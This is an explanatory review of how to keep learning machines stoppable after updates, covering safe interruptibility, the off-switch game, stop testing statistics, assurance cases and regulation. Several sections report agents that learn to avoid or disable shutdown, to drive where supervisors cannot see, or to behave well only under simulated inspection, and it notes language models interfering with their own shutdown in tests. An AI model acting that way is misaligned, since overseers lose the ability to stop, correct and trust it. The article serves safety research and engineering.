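U = R(s) − αe^(βt).

If the largest possible reward is 100, α is 1 and β is 1 per hour, the penalty exceeds every reward after ln 100 = 4.6 hours. A system that maximises U then has nothing to gain by continuing, provided that stopping also stops the penalty. Unlike a counter, the penalty does not guarantee that a network will stop if it has learned to pursue some other aim, a possibility that Melo and colleagues discuss.

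They also warn that halting does not guarantee alignment, which they take to mean that a system does what its designers intended. For example, a program that drives the vehicle into a rack and then ends also halts. In their view, guaranteed halting only makes alignment decidable.

Even if a program always halts, checking that it never produces an unsafe output can be undecidable unless its inputs are limited. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program Q for n steps and output "unsafe" if Q has finished by then. It halts for every n, but determining whether it ever outputs "unsafe" requires determining whether Q ever finishes, which is the halting problem. The difficulty does not arise for a single camera picture, which has a fixed size, but it does for a stream of pictures with no limit on its length.

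In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues with a related objection. An algorithm can check one fixed, finite system, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary property holds across all possible finite systems. This limit matters for an AI system that might rebuild itself in any form, but the warehouse vehicle's maker needs a guarantee only for the few models it sells.

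### Finite but too large

A real computer has limited memory. With b bits it has at most 2ᵇ states, so a program that receives no new input must either finish or return to an earlier state within 2ᵇ steps. Strictly speaking, this makes the halting problem decidable for every real controller. This is little help for a vehicle computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, because b is 64 billion.

Melo and colleagues recognise this and suggest designing systems with a limit nearer 2⁸⁰ steps than 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Even 2⁸⁰ steps are too many to check one at a time, since this would take 38 million years at a billion steps a second. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which is finite but has about 10⁴⁴ positions. He also points out that checking a single finite system can be PSPACE-hard, and no known method solves PSPACE-hard problems quickly in every case.

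Such worst cases matter less to an engineer who can choose a simple design. Suppose the vehicle's stop circuit has a button, a latch and a power relay, each with two positions, and a timer that counts from 0 to 10. It has 2 × 2 × 2 × 11 = 88 states. A computer can combine each state with every signal the circuit accepts from the network and confirm that pressing the button always opens the relay within ten ticks. This takes less than a second, and the result holds for every network the maker might install. Other proofs don't need to list states; the braking formula, for example, covers infinitely many speeds and distances in one line of algebra.

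### What stopping does not undo

Cutting the power stops a program from issuing commands, but the effects of its earlier commands remain. The warehouse vehicle still needs its full stopping distance, and a raised load stays raised. If Knight Capital had disconnected its router after one minute, it would still have owned the shares bought in that minute. A program may also have copied itself to another computer or passed a task to another machine. Nayebi's conditions therefore extend to every agent the first one creates, and a stop command for a fleet has to reach any vehicle carrying out another's instructions.

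The step counter and the power cut support the command claim, that a stop takes effect whatever the network is doing, but they do not establish that the vehicle will be safe where it stops. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every control program whether it will ever drive the vehicle into a place where stopping is dangerous, because that is a question about the program's behaviour. Engineers avoid this question by adding a monitor that keeps the vehicle out of such places whichever program is running.

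### Restricting the updates

Gumbau Mezquita also proves a theorem about systems that modify themselves, where a rule turns each version of a system into the next. A version is safe if it has a given safety property. Under certain conditions, including that the rule makes at least one safe version unsafe, no algorithm can decide for every version whether the next change will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status.

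A system can have a lasting certificate of safety even if its behaviour never stops changing. For example, a maker can permanently certify a vehicle that alternates forever between two verified networks. Gumbau Mezquita therefore goes too far in concluding that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have such a certificate. *The Unverifiability* itself later notes that the theorem need not apply if designers restrict the system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes.

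The theorem is also less of a problem for updates that a maker sends out, because the maker can examine the new version directly before release. It matters more for a vehicle that retrains itself. Gumbau Mezquita suggests that such a system could halt after each change until a verifier has checked the result. If the vehicle instead adopted the new network at once, it could travel 43 kilometres under an unchecked controller during a six-hour proof. Letting the old network drive until the proof was complete would be less disruptive than halting.

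For routine updates, the maker can define a class of permitted updates in advance and prove that every update in it is safe. For the warehouse vehicle, the class might contain every update that changes only the parameters of a network with a fixed layout and leaves the monitor, the backup controller and the speed limit untouched. A simple program can check whether an update belongs to the class by comparing files, without predicting what the new network will do. All networks in the class need the same number of calculations, so none can trap the computer in an endless loop, and the monitor handles any command they issue. The certified regions of parameters described earlier are narrower classes of the same kind.

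An update that raises the top speed, or that lets the network keep calculating until its confidence is high enough, falls outside this class and would need a new proof. By Rice's theorem, no class with a reliable membership test can contain all the safe programs and no others, so a class that excludes every unsafe update must also exclude some safe ones.

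## Can a system that learns in use come to avoid being stopped?

If the warehouse vehicle retrains itself each night on the day's driving, it also learns from the day's stops. Suppose it uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, and the reward is given for each pallet delivered. A stopped vehicle delivers fewer pallets, so the training makes whatever the vehicle was doing before the stop less likely. If a supervisor usually stops it near the packing station, where the cameras have a clear view, the vehicle may learn to drive behind the racks, where nobody sees it. People would then have fewer occasions to press the red button, even though it still works. This can happen even if the network has no representation of a button or a supervisor.

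The same thing can happen without any learning on board, if the maker counts interrupted trips as failures in its own retraining.

### Two routes to the loading bay

Suppose a delivery by the short route, past the packing station, earns 10 points, and a delivery by the long route, behind the racks, earns 8. The supervisor stops the vehicle at the packing station on half of the short trips, and a stopped trip earns nothing. The short route then averages 5 points, so a vehicle that maximises its average will take the long one. It would do the same whenever the supervisor stopped more than one short trip in five.

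Whether the vehicle learns to do this depends on the update rule. Two textbook methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total reward to come if the vehicle takes action a in situation s. After each step they move the estimate towards the reward just received, r, plus the value of what comes next in the new situation, s′:

- Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]
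- Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ Q(s′, a_next)]

Here α sets the size of the correction, and γ can make later rewards count for less, though it is 1 in this example. Q-learning uses the value of the best action a′ available in the new situation, while Sarsa uses the value of a_next, the action the vehicle takes there.

At the packing station, carrying on is worth 10 and halting is worth 0. A stop forces the vehicle to halt. Q-learning still updates its estimate for the short route using 10, because carrying on remains the best action in its table, so the estimate stays at 10. Sarsa uses the value of the action actually taken, which is 0. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, three stops in a row lower its estimate from 10 to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29. The long route now has the higher value, so the vehicle using Sarsa switches to it.

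A small change to Sarsa, called Safe Sarsa, prevents this. After a stop, Safe Sarsa updates its estimate using an action drawn from the vehicle's own policy (its rule for choosing actions) instead of the forced action. Here that action is normally to carry on, so the estimate stays close to 10.

### Learning as if nobody will press the button again

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proposed Safe Sarsa and the theory behind it. Its example is a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important.

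Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own policy, so that it does not count as part of the task. A learner is "safely interruptible" if its policy, despite repeated interruptions, approaches the one that would be best with no further interruptions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, describes the aim as agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". A vehicle that loses points for every minute of driving, for example, might learn to provoke interruptions because they end the losses.

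Q-learning and Safe Sarsa meet the definition, but ordinary Sarsa does not. The proof requires the learner to keep trying every action in every situation forever, while the share of random trials shrinks towards zero. A supervisor who stopped the vehicle at the packing station every time would break this condition. The vehicle would never discover that carrying on earns 10 points, and if its table started at zero, even Q-learning would settle on the long route.

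Orseau and Armstrong therefore let a stop request take effect only with probability θ at each step, and raise θ towards 1 as learning proceeds. One schedule that satisfies the proof is

θ = 1 − c/log t

at step t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the request still fails at 7% of steps after a million steps, or 28 hours at ten steps a second. A smaller c reduces the failures but also slows the exploration. No emergency stop may work like this, so the maker would have to collect the missing experience in a simulator or a fenced-off hall.

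The guarantee also applies only in the long run and doesn't limit how much a learner avoids stops in its first year. For Q-learning and Safe Sarsa, it assumes a finite table of situations, so it doesn't cover a network that estimates values from camera images. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust the policy directly, now common in robotics, are as easy to modify. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several learners at once. This matters for a fleet, because stopping one vehicle may teach the others that the aisle behind it is often blocked.

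### Which learners disable the switch

Sarsa and Q-learning respond differently to interruptions because of whether the update uses the action the policy would have chosen or the one the machine carried out. *AI Safety Gridworlds* attributed the difference to Sarsa being "on-policy", meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, whereas Q-learning can learn about one policy while following another. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this is not the cause, since a version of Sarsa that uses the intended next action is still on-policy yet ignores interruptions.

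Four methods were tested on two small grids. On one, a supervisor could hold the robot in place unless it first moved onto a button that disabled the off switch. On the other, the robot could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random.

| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the intended next action | No | Yes |
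| Sarsa, using the action carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by total reward | Yes | No |

The methods that ignored the off switch also failed to learn that whisky would disrupt their later moves. A warehouse vehicle trained this way might keep driving over a rough floor that damages its steering. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can sometimes avoid the problem by recording damage as a change in the surroundings and treating only stops as overrides.

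In a third test, a supervisor simulated the robot's policy before letting it do a real task. The robot could exploit a flaw in the reward for extra points, but the supervisor aborted the real task if the robot did so in simulation. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that did the task properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning's policies exploited the flaw in both, and the supervisor caught them every time. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's result arguably preferable, although it earned less, because the supervisor can see that the reward is wrong. The test environments were very small, so the results show what each method can learn, but not how often a real controller would learn it.

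### Stops as a training signal

Developers sometimes want a machine to learn from being stopped. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), a real car learned to follow a 250-metre stretch of road, and each attempt ended when the safety driver took over or pressed the emergency stop. *RLIF* (2023) goes further and uses people's interventions as the only source of reward, all of it negative. A good argument for this is that people usually have a reason for stopping a machine, and a learner that ignores every stop discards that information.

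A stop rules out one behaviour without specifying a better one. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, gave a simulated moon lander a reward of −1 for each emergency stop and 0 otherwise. A simple rule stopped the lander when it came down too fast near the ground. The lander was trained only to avoid stops, as in *RLIF*, and it learned to stay away from the ground and never landed.

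Pronovost and colleagues attribute this to how much information the stops carry. If a supervisor stopped the machine for every action that differed from an expert's, only the expert's behaviour would avoid all stops, but if the supervisor objects to just one action in one place, a huge number of policies avoid them, many of them useless. They therefore add a penalty for departing from an earlier policy that already reflects some knowledge of the task. With this penalty, the lander landed, and the method also did better than plain avoidance in simulations of other machines. However, all the stops came from programs, and human supervisors may be less consistent.

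A fall in the number of stops is weak evidence that a vehicle drives better. A human supervisor sees only some aisles, so a network can reduce that person's stops by driving where the person can't see. The evidence is stronger if the stop mechanism covers every place equally. When a Simplex monitor checks for obstacles everywhere, a network can reduce takeovers only by staying well inside the recoverable states. Phan and colleagues could therefore train their network with penalties for leaving those states.

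### When control returns to the learner

A stop can also affect how a learned controller behaves afterwards. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated a drone that flew among ten others and was controlled by a network with a memory of recent events. They ran each scenario twice, once undisturbed and once with a supervisor taking over for a second or two. In 15% of these pairs, the drone collided after the network regained control but did not collide in the undisturbed run. Clearing the memory when control returned made the problem worse because it also removed useful information. Three designs that signalled to the network when someone had replaced its command reduced the 15% figure to between 4% and 6%.

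During training, Conrad and colleagues gave the network no direct credit or blame for commands that the drone had not carried out. This probably does not make the drone safely interruptible, because the part of the system that predicts future reward still learned from the overridden steps. If a supervisor intervened mainly in one area and this reduced the reward, the predicted reward for that area would fall, and training would steer the drone away from it. The overrides in training came at random times, so the drone could do little to avoid them, and the experiment did not test for avoidance.

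### A reason to leave the switch alone

Another approach is to give the system a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to benefit a person but doesn't know exactly what that person wants. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

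Suppose that, as far as the robot knows, U is equally likely to lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, because the gains and losses cancel out. If the robot waits, and the person knows U and stops every harmful action, half the cases give 0 and the others average 0.5. Waiting is therefore worth

½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.25.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a person reliably stops harmful actions and allows beneficial ones, waiting for that person's decision is never worse for the robot than acting at once, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm. A stop gives this robot evidence that the action would have done harm, whereas for an ordinary reward maximiser it is only lost reward.

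The advantage shrinks as the robot grows more certain. People also make mistakes, so the next table assumes that the person gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate.

| The robot's belief about U | Acting at once | Waiting, if the person never errs | Error rate above which acting at once is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Anywhere from −0.1 to 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.405 | 1.2% |
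| Anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |

The middle row is a rescaled example from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), in which an assistant decides whether to book a hotel. A system that keeps learning tends to move down the table because experience narrows its uncertainty, so its reason to wait may be strongest at delivery and weaken with use.

One reply is that a confident machine is sometimes right to overrule people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. Neth answers that this is reassuring only if the machine's initial beliefs are sound, and that specifying sound beliefs is presumably as hard as specifying the right reward, which is the problem the game was meant to avoid. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) recommends building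 systems that account for their own uncertainty, because a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch if people are prone to error. But the designer can't simply add more uncertainty, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies becomes less useful.

Other objections apply even when the person is careful. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a programming mistake, such as a reversed sign in the robot's model of the reward, can remove the incentive to accept shutdown. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot may have reason to disable its switch when it and a perfectly rational person see different things. For example, a vehicle whose scanner shows a clear aisle might discount a stop from a supervisor whose camera view is blocked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge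 that if the robot can learn about U in some other way, it may do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide.

*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which such an assistant does obey. Two of them are that the person never requests a needless shutdown and that the assistant knows what the person has observed. A supervisor who presses the stop button by mistake breaks the first condition. The game offers a sensible design aim for advanced systems, but it is not a safe substitute for a stop that works regardless of the machine's beliefs.

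### Requirements for a system that learns

In tests, some language models have interfered with their own shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers of AI agents to put the stop outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with it. *Tripwire* (2026) describes a robot agent that writes small programs to interrupt itself, for example when a person comes close. These programs raised the safety rate from 61.3% to 81.3% in simulated scenes. They are a useful addition but do not meet the standard, because the agent can rewrite the conditions that trigger them. The warehouse vehicle's separately wired button meets the standard. However, the network chooses the route, so the maker should also close any aisle where nobody could see the vehicle or reach the button.

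Deleting interrupted trips from the training data does not remove the influence of stops. Suppose the packing station is crowded half the time, and the short route earns 10 points when the station is quiet but would earn only 2 when it is crowded. The supervisor stops the vehicle whenever the station is crowded. Without stops, the short route would average 6 points, less than the long route's 8. If the maker deletes the interrupted trips, only the 10-point trips remain, and the vehicle learns to prefer the short route. The maker should keep the interrupted trips and estimate, perhaps in a simulator, how each would have ended. If a stop revealed a real fault, such as driving too close to a person, training can penalise that behaviour whether or not anyone pressed the button.

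No general method can show that an arbitrary learner will never come to avoid stops, but the maker can measure whether a particular vehicle has. Suppose that before a month of learning, the vehicle made 80 of every 100 trips by the short route, where a supervisor could see it, and the supervisor stopped 20 of those trips. After the month, it makes 20 of every 100 trips by that route, and the supervisor stops 5. Stops have fallen by three quarters, but the supervisor still stops one short trip in four, so the vehicle drives no better on that route and spends far more time out of sight. The maker should therefore check, after each learning period, how the stop rate on each route and the share of driving within a supervisor's view have changed. If that share has fallen for no good reason, the maker should return the vehicle to its previous version before the next shift.

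## What can testing show after each update?

The maker can also test the stop directly after an update by driving the warehouse vehicle at full speed with a full load, pressing the red button and measuring how far it travels before it stops. One successful test is weak evidence that the stop is reliable, because a stop that fails once in a hundred attempts would almost always pass a single test.

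### How many stops are enough?

If a stop fails with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others, it succeeds n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The maker wants a run so long that a stop this bad would get through it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

After 2,995 test stops without a failure, the maker can state with 95% confidence that the stop fails less than once in a thousand attempts. If the test plan allows one failure, the same claim requires about 4,740 stops.

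If the maker releases an update every week and restarts testing from zero each time, it needs 155,740 stops a year. At 20 seconds per attempt, one test vehicle would be busy for about 17 hours a week, which is tedious but feasible. Safety integrity level 4 requires a failure probability below one in ten thousand, which takes 29,956 stops per update. A vehicle working day and night would finish just as the next update arrived. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC's general standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at this level but notes that extreme reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Demonstrating safety on public roads takes far more testing. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, cite a calculation that a self-driving car would need 275 million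 miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than the average American driver.

The formula also requires the trials to be independent and representative of real use. Stopping 2,995 times in the same dry hall with the same pallet comes close to repeating one test. If one real stop in twenty happens on a wet floor and the brakes fail there, tests in the dry hall will miss the failure. Even a representative sample may contain few of the hardest cases. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) tested a learned cruise control at successive points in its training. Its measured safety varied between these points, and no version was completely safe once the tests included starts close to the braking limit. The maker therefore needs a representative sample to estimate the failure rate and a separate set of hard cases to find faults.

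Recording only whether each stop passed or failed also loses information. Suppose twenty stops before an update average 1.20 metres, give or take a few centimetres, and twenty stops after it average 1.35 metres. All forty are within the scanner's range of 1.6 metres, so the pass count is the same, but the distances clearly show that something has changed.

### When an old record still counts

Engineering standards accept some "proven in use" arguments, which rely on the service record of an existing component. But in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) point out that the usual statistical methods require the system and its use to stay the same, so any change invalidates the record. Even if the previous version stopped half a million times without a failure, testing would have to start again from zero after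 an update, which seems wasteful.

Some industries accept a comparison with the old system instead. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites French railway law, which requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before. The paper also shows that an assessor who starts by assuming the old software's reliability will be too optimistic after testing the new software, even if they are certain that it is better. One reason is that an upgrade may make a fault rarer without removing it, and tests are more likely to miss a rarer fault.

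Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference. A Bayesian calculation starts from a degree of belief and adjusts it as evidence arrives. The conservative version asks the assessor for only a few beliefs that can be defended, then uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with them. Here the main belief is φ, the probability that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. If the old version has a practically unlimited record without failures, the confidence that the new one fails no more than once in 1/p attempts, after n successful stops, is at least

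φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where ε is a stricter failure probability that the assessor thought the old version had some chance of meeting.

If φ = 0.9, p = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the odds that the new version is good enough are 9 to 1 before any tests. Each successful stop multiplies those odds by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes 830 successful stops instead of 2,995.

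The weak point is φ, which is a judgement:

| Belief that the update made the stop no less safe (φ) | Successful stops needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | None |

If one of a maker's last 20 updates made the stop worse, the true chance that an update doesn't make it worse could still be 80% rather than 95%. The maker might nevertheless claim 95% and skip the tests. A researcher who worked on these methods concedes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

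The maker also has to justify the phrase "however safe the old one was". Under the weaker claim that new versions are usually better than old ones, more good experience with the old version will, beyond a certain point, lower confidence in the new one, because a very safe predecessor is harder to match. The stronger claim is reasonable if the new version can fail only in situations where the old one would also have failed. Adding a second, independent scanner that can only trigger extra braking meets this condition, but retraining a person detector does not, because the new network may miss people whom the old one recognised.

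If the stop doesn't involve the network, and the monitor, brakes and speed limit are unchanged, the old record of the brakes still applies. The design justifies this, so the maker doesn't need to estimate φ.

### A better driver and a less effective brake

A maker might hope to test the monitor once and reuse the result. If the network causes a dangerous situation every 100 hours and the monitor handles 99% of them, an accident should happen every 10,000 hours. After retraining, the maker would seem to need to remeasure only how often the network causes dangerous situations.

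Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, showed that this shortcut can fail. They saved a learned driver at five stages of its training and paired each version with the same laser-based emergency brake. Each version drove 2,400 simulated trips, divided equally among four levels of traffic. On the 600 trips with twice the usual number of vehicles and the usual number of pedestrians, the second and fifth versions compared as follows:

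| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the emergency brake | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of these crashes that the brake prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the brake | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version drove better on its own, but the car as a whole crashed more often. The new version had apparently learned to avoid many of the situations the brake handled well, so a larger share of the remaining ones were too difficult for the brake.

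Both versions drove very badly, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not that it is common. A Simplex monitor with a valid proof avoids the problem because its guarantee holds whatever the network does. If an emergency brake has no such proof, the maker has to retest it with every new network.

### Tests before release

The maker has a range of tests to choose from. In the table they run roughly from the least realistic to the most.

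| Method | Which claim it tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | The software's part of the command claim, and the safe-state claim in recorded cases | Situations nobody recorded, and the physical brakes |
| Simulation | Time and distance, and the safe state, in many situations | Anything the simulator's equations leave out |
| Fault injection | The command claim when other parts are failing | Faults nobody thought to inject |
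| Shadow running | Part of the safe-state claim, from what the new network would have done | Everything that would follow from its own actions |
| Release to a few machines | All three, in ordinary work | Rare faults and unusual sites |
| Live stop drills | The command claim, and time and distance | Places and conditions outside the drill |
| In-service monitoring | All three, if the records are detailed enough | Stops that should have happened but didn't |

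*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests running targeted regression tests after minor changes, and evaluating the system again when an update alters the machine's body, physical abilities, exposure to hazards or core behaviour.

A regression suite is a fixed set of cases that the old version handled correctly and that the maker reruns on each new version. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, applied this test strictly to simulated humanoid robots that had to recover from pushes. Each update added a new recovery skill and a rule for when to use it, and was accepted only if the robot recovered from the new pushes and repeated every protected earlier success exactly. After two updates in each of four series, the robots recovered from 62 more of 192 pushes not used in training and lost none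 of the original controller's successes. Without the rule that kept new skills away from old successes, the robots recovered in 33 more cases but failed in eight protected ones.

This is one of the few direct before-and-after measurements of a fallback, but it is a limited model for the warehouse vehicle. The updates added skills to a frozen controller, whereas ordinary retraining changes the whole network. Exact repetition is also possible only in a deterministic simulation, because no real vehicle drives exactly the same path twice. The warehouse version of the rule would need a tolerance, such as 5 centimetres of extra stopping distance.

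Simulation lets the maker vary speeds, loads and floors thousands of times overnight. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) simulated a vehicle with a learned controller and a safety filter. The filter kept the distance to each obstacle above the braking distance, mv²/(2F), where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed and F its braking force. When they changed the mass or the braking force but left the old values in the filter, the vehicle hit obstacles. Updating the filter removed the collisions. This kind of fault is easy to find in simulation if someone thinks to vary the right number. But the simulator may be wrong, as with the delivery robot that stayed within a metre of its path in simulation and strayed 11 metres in reality.

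Fault injection means breaking something on purpose. An engineer might freeze the network's program, overload its processor or make it send random commands, then press the button and see whether the vehicle still stops within 1.2 metres. Fault injection is the most direct test of the condition "whatever the rest of the system is doing". *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) injected faults into a robot arm controlled by a learned policy. Without a protective stop, the arm left its permitted space in 83 of 180 faulty runs. The paper's monitor compares the arm's motion with a learned description of safe behaviour, and an alarm sets the motion command to zero and locks the joints. The monitor raised no alarm in fault-free runs. However, it depends on the combination of the policy and the learned description, so the maker has to test that combination again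 after changing either one.

### Tests on working vehicles

In shadow running, the new network receives live data in a real warehouse while the old one still drives. This is a good test for a person detector, because whenever the old detector brakes and the new one would not have, someone can look at the picture and decide which was right. It is a poorer test for a network that chooses routes. If the new network would have turned left where the old one turned right, nobody learns what the vehicle would have met on the left. Shadow running also can't show whether the new version leaves the brakes enough time, because its commands never reach the motors.

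The next step is to release the update to a few vehicles. If each vehicle's virtual bumper triggers thirty stops a day, ten vehicles make 300 stops a day and reach the 2,995 needed in ten days. A maker with weekly updates would need at least 15 vehicles to finish in time. These stops represent normal operation better than test stops do, but they involve real people and racks. If the true failure rate were one in a thousand, about three of the 2,995 stops would fail, so a small release cannot replace the earlier tests.

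Bishop and colleagues propose deciding how fast to expand such a release by calculating a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation for which the risk of an accident stays below an agreed limit. Safe operation extends the horizon, but a larger fleet uses it up sooner. If each vehicle makes 100 trips a day, a horizon of 10,000 trips lasts ten days for ten vehicles and one day for a hundred. The method works only for situations that come up during the early release, so a trial in a flat region would probably have missed Volvo's brake fault.

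Live stop drills check the actual button, wiring and brakes on vehicles in use. A supervisor might stop each vehicle once a week at full speed with a heavy load, and again after every update before it returns to work. A good drill tests each channel separately, as the NRC required after Salem. Drills are cheap, and they catch worn brakes as well as bad updates. But people usually hold them in a clear aisle at a quiet hour, which provides little evidence about a stop on a ramp in front of a fire exit.

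In-service monitoring records what happens in ordinary work. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that what assessors can conclude from these records depends on how detailed they are. In their invented example, a monitor made 50,000 decisions in one set of driving conditions. It twice intervened needlessly and twice failed to intervene when it should have. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not show how many were dangerous, and they found that even assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

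It is also difficult to tell whether an intervention was necessary, because the vehicle might not have hurt anyone even without braking. Someone has to use the data from before the stop to reconstruct what would have happened if the vehicle had not braked. A useful record for the warehouse vehicle would therefore include the software version, speed, load and sensor data, along with the delay, stopping distance and final position.

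Few researchers have tested whether these methods work over a long series of updates. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the safety of world models, which are learned models that predict the consequences of a machine's actions. Most of the studies they examined tested a single detector, controller switch or release, and they found that direct evidence for automatically recertifying continuously updated systems "remains sparse". They recommend setting the pass marks before anyone sees the results, and testing the rollback too. They count a rollback as successful only if the whole earlier combination is back in place, passes a set test and is working again before a deadline.

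### Keeping the argument up to date

All this evidence belongs in the assurance case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the warehouse vehicle, the main claim might be that it is haltable. The command, time-and-distance and safe-state claims support that main claim, and tests, proofs and inspections support each of them. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) stresses that the evidence for a learned component must cover its training data and deployment as well as tests of the finished network.

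Suppose the maker retrains the network that chooses routes. Change-impact analysis then identifies the evidence that the new version affects:

- The wiring inspection behind the command claim still holds, but the fault-injection tests need repeating if the new network uses more processor time.
- The measured stopping distances still hold if the brakes, loads and enforced speed limit are the same.
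- The simulations behind the safe-state claim are out of date, because the new network may take the vehicle to different places. Until the maker reruns them, that claim has lost part of its support.

Each piece of evidence needs a label with the version and conditions it applies to. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends such labels for AI services, and also a list of the changes that should trigger a new assessment. The version of an AI service includes the standing instructions, filters and routing around the model, so the provider can invalidate an assessment by changing any of these, without retraining the model.

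Critics object that assurance cases can become paperwork. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed the danger. The people who wrote it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became a "tickbox" exercise. The danger came partly from later modifications, including the refuelling equipment, so the long record did not fully apply to the aircraft that crashed.

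Frequent updates increase this temptation. An engineer who has to approve a case with 150 parts every few weeks may change little more than the version number. Software can help by marking evidence as out of date whenever a component changes. Salako and Muhammad also mention *Assurance 2.0*, an approach that requires whoever writes a case to record and answer "defeaters", or reasons why the argument might be wrong. This works best if somebody outside the project looks for the defeaters, because a complete set of up-to-date test results can still omit an important test.

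## What do the rules require, and do they require it again after an update?

A maker that never tests the warehouse vehicle's stop after an update may still be within the law. The main current and upcoming rules all deal with stopping, but none requires a new stop test after every update. The requirements an update triggers usually depend on whether the maker planned it or whether it changes something an authority has approved.

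| Rule | What it covers | What an update can trigger | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU machinery regulation | Machines, including driverless trucks | A log entry for safety software, and a new assessment after a "substantial modification" | In force, applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | A new assessment, unless the first one covered the change | In force, but high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
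| US medical device law | Medical devices, including those with AI | A new submission for significant changes, unless they follow an authorised plan | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated road vehicles | A check under Regulation 156, and sometimes an extended approval | Voted, open to objections until 30 January 2027 |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI models offered as a service | Nothing specific | A bill, not law |

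### Stopping a machine under European law

The European Union's machinery regulation covers the warehouse vehicle but not cars, trains or aircraft. Like ISO 13850, it requires an emergency stop that works in every operating mode, and nothing may impede the stopping of moving parts. Manufacturers may omit the emergency stop only on hand-held or hand-guided machines, or where it would not reduce the risk.

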